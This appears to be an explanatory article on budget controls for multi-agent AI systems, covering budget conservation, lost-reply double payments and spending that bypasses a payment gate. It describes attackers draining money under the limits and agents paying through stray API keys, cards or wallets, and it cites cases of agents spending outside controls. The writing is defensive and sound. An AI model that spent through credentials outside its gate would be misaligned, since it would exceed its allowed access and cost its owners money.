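Ye and Tan's conservation law serves the same purpose among agents working on one job by keeping sub-agents' shares within the main agent's budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) does part of the check before the first model call. For every agent in the plan, the software adds the agent's own expected cost to its sub-agents' budgets and rejects the plan if the sum exceeds the agent's budget. A main agent that has $20 and expects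 to spend $5 itself can have three sub-agents with $5 each, but not four.

Retries draw on the same pool as first attempts, so an attacker who makes a sub-agent fail repeatedly doesn't increase the budget. The paper proves that total spending then stays within the original budget as long as each agent stays within its own share, but one agent in Ye and Tan's experiment overran its share.

When agents share a spending ceiling, one compromised agent can use up the money that all the others need. Giving each agent a separate share under the ceiling prevents this, but leaves some money idle when an agent doesn't need its full share.

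Spending limits don't stop an attacker who keeps the agent's spending below all of them. Suppose an agent normally spends $10 a day, with limits of $20 a day and $400 a month. An attacker who adds $2 a day costs the owner $60 over 30 days, and the total of $360 is still under the monthly limit. The owner could detect the extra spending by comparing the average cost of a finished task with the average from earlier months. One day's figures wouldn't be enough because the same task can easily cost twice as much on one run as on another. Looking for a small loss may cost more than the loss itself, but the limits at least keep the loss small.

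### Refunds for payments that later go through

With several agents on different machines, the ledger itself can end up with a wrong balance. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show how three payments can get through on a budget for two:

1. A coordinating program may make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B.
2. B makes its payment.
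3. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
4. After a while the coordinator assumes that A has failed, takes back A's unused payment and gives it to B.
5. B makes a second payment.
6. A's original request, which was only delayed, goes through as well.

Every step follows the rule that the workers' budgets can't total more than the coordinator's. The error is in step 4, where the coordinator treats silence as proof that no money was spent. This can happen without anyone deceiving a model, because the wrong figure for the remaining budget is in the software meant to correct the model's mistakes. Zhu and Wang treat this as a fault of unreliable networks, but a dishonest seller could presumably cause it on purpose by delaying its confirmations.

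Their remedy is to keep an uncertain payment reserved until its outcome is proven. If each payment is $10 and the budget is $20, A's $10 stays reserved after the reply is lost. B can't spend it, and the total remains at $20 even if A's request goes through a week later. The money becomes available again only when the gateway has reliable confirmation that the payment didn't happen and no longer can. If nobody can establish that, the system writes the money off permanently.

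The rules also assign each unit of budget to one agent at a time, so when two branches of a job come together, the system counts a unit only once, even if both branches refer to it. Each payment also has its own identifying key, so the gateway can recognise a repeated request and avoid paying again.

Zhu and Wang tested the design by using software to explore the possible orders of events in small models of the system, and by crashing two cooperating processes at moments when a crash could cause errors. Spending stayed within the budget in every case they examined. The tests used no real AI models or payment services.

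The guarantee covers only overspending, so an attacker can still keep the agent from finishing its task. A seller that never confirms anything can tie up the agent's whole budget in pending payments. An operator can contain this by limiting how much money may be pending with any one seller.

### Spending that the gate does not see

All of these measures depend on paid calls going through the gate, and Zhu and Wang state this as a condition of their proofs. An agent that holds a second API key, a stored payment card or a cryptocurrency wallet can spend money that never appears in the gate's ledger, and a deceived agent might do so without intending to evade the limit.

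There appears to be no first-hand public account of an attacker getting an agent around a working gate in this way. The closest cases had no gate. Improvado's agent spent money with a key from a local file, and the Lobstar Wilde agent gave away its tokens through a wallet. Both cases show that agents use whatever credentials they can reach.

Limits set by a model provider have a similar gap. Khan recommends the provider's own cap to customers who use just one provider, because no code on the customer's side can bypass it. But he points out that the session budgets on AWS Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, can't enforce a total across several providers or separate limits for the agents within a session. A customer with a $20 cap at each of two providers can spend $40 in total. A budgeting library can cover several providers, but it counts only calls from programs that use it.

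Even a call that passes through the gate can start charges that the gate doesn't record. Suppose an agent pays two cents for a call that starts a cloud server costing $3 an hour. The gate records two cents, while the server adds $72 a day to a different bill until someone turns it off. To keep these charges within the limit, the gate would have to reserve the cost of the server's maximum running time and make sure the server shuts down when that time is over.

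An attack can also do harm that never appears on a bill as a separate charge. When Zhou and colleagues ran their attack on their own machines, other work on those machines slowed down by about half. A company that runs its own models might have set their price to zero, and LiteLLM skips several budget checks for such models. For these models, limits on tokens and simultaneous requests are more useful than a dollar budget.

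The main counter-measure is to leave the agent with no other way to pay. The gate holds all the credentials, and the network blocks the agent's machine from reaching paid services directly. Zhu and Wang also put a check at the receiving end. Before a payment leaves, the system issues a signed permit that names the recipient, the action and the maximum charge. The gateway accepts nothing without a permit, so an agent that manages to contact it directly still can't make a payment there.

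Owners can look for routes they have missed by comparing each invoice with the gate's ledger. A charge with no matching entry means something paid without going through the gate. The comparison only catches money already spent, so every account and card the agent can reach also needs its own limit. If a provider account is limited to $100 and a payment card to $200, an agent that bypasses its $20 gate can cost the owner $300.
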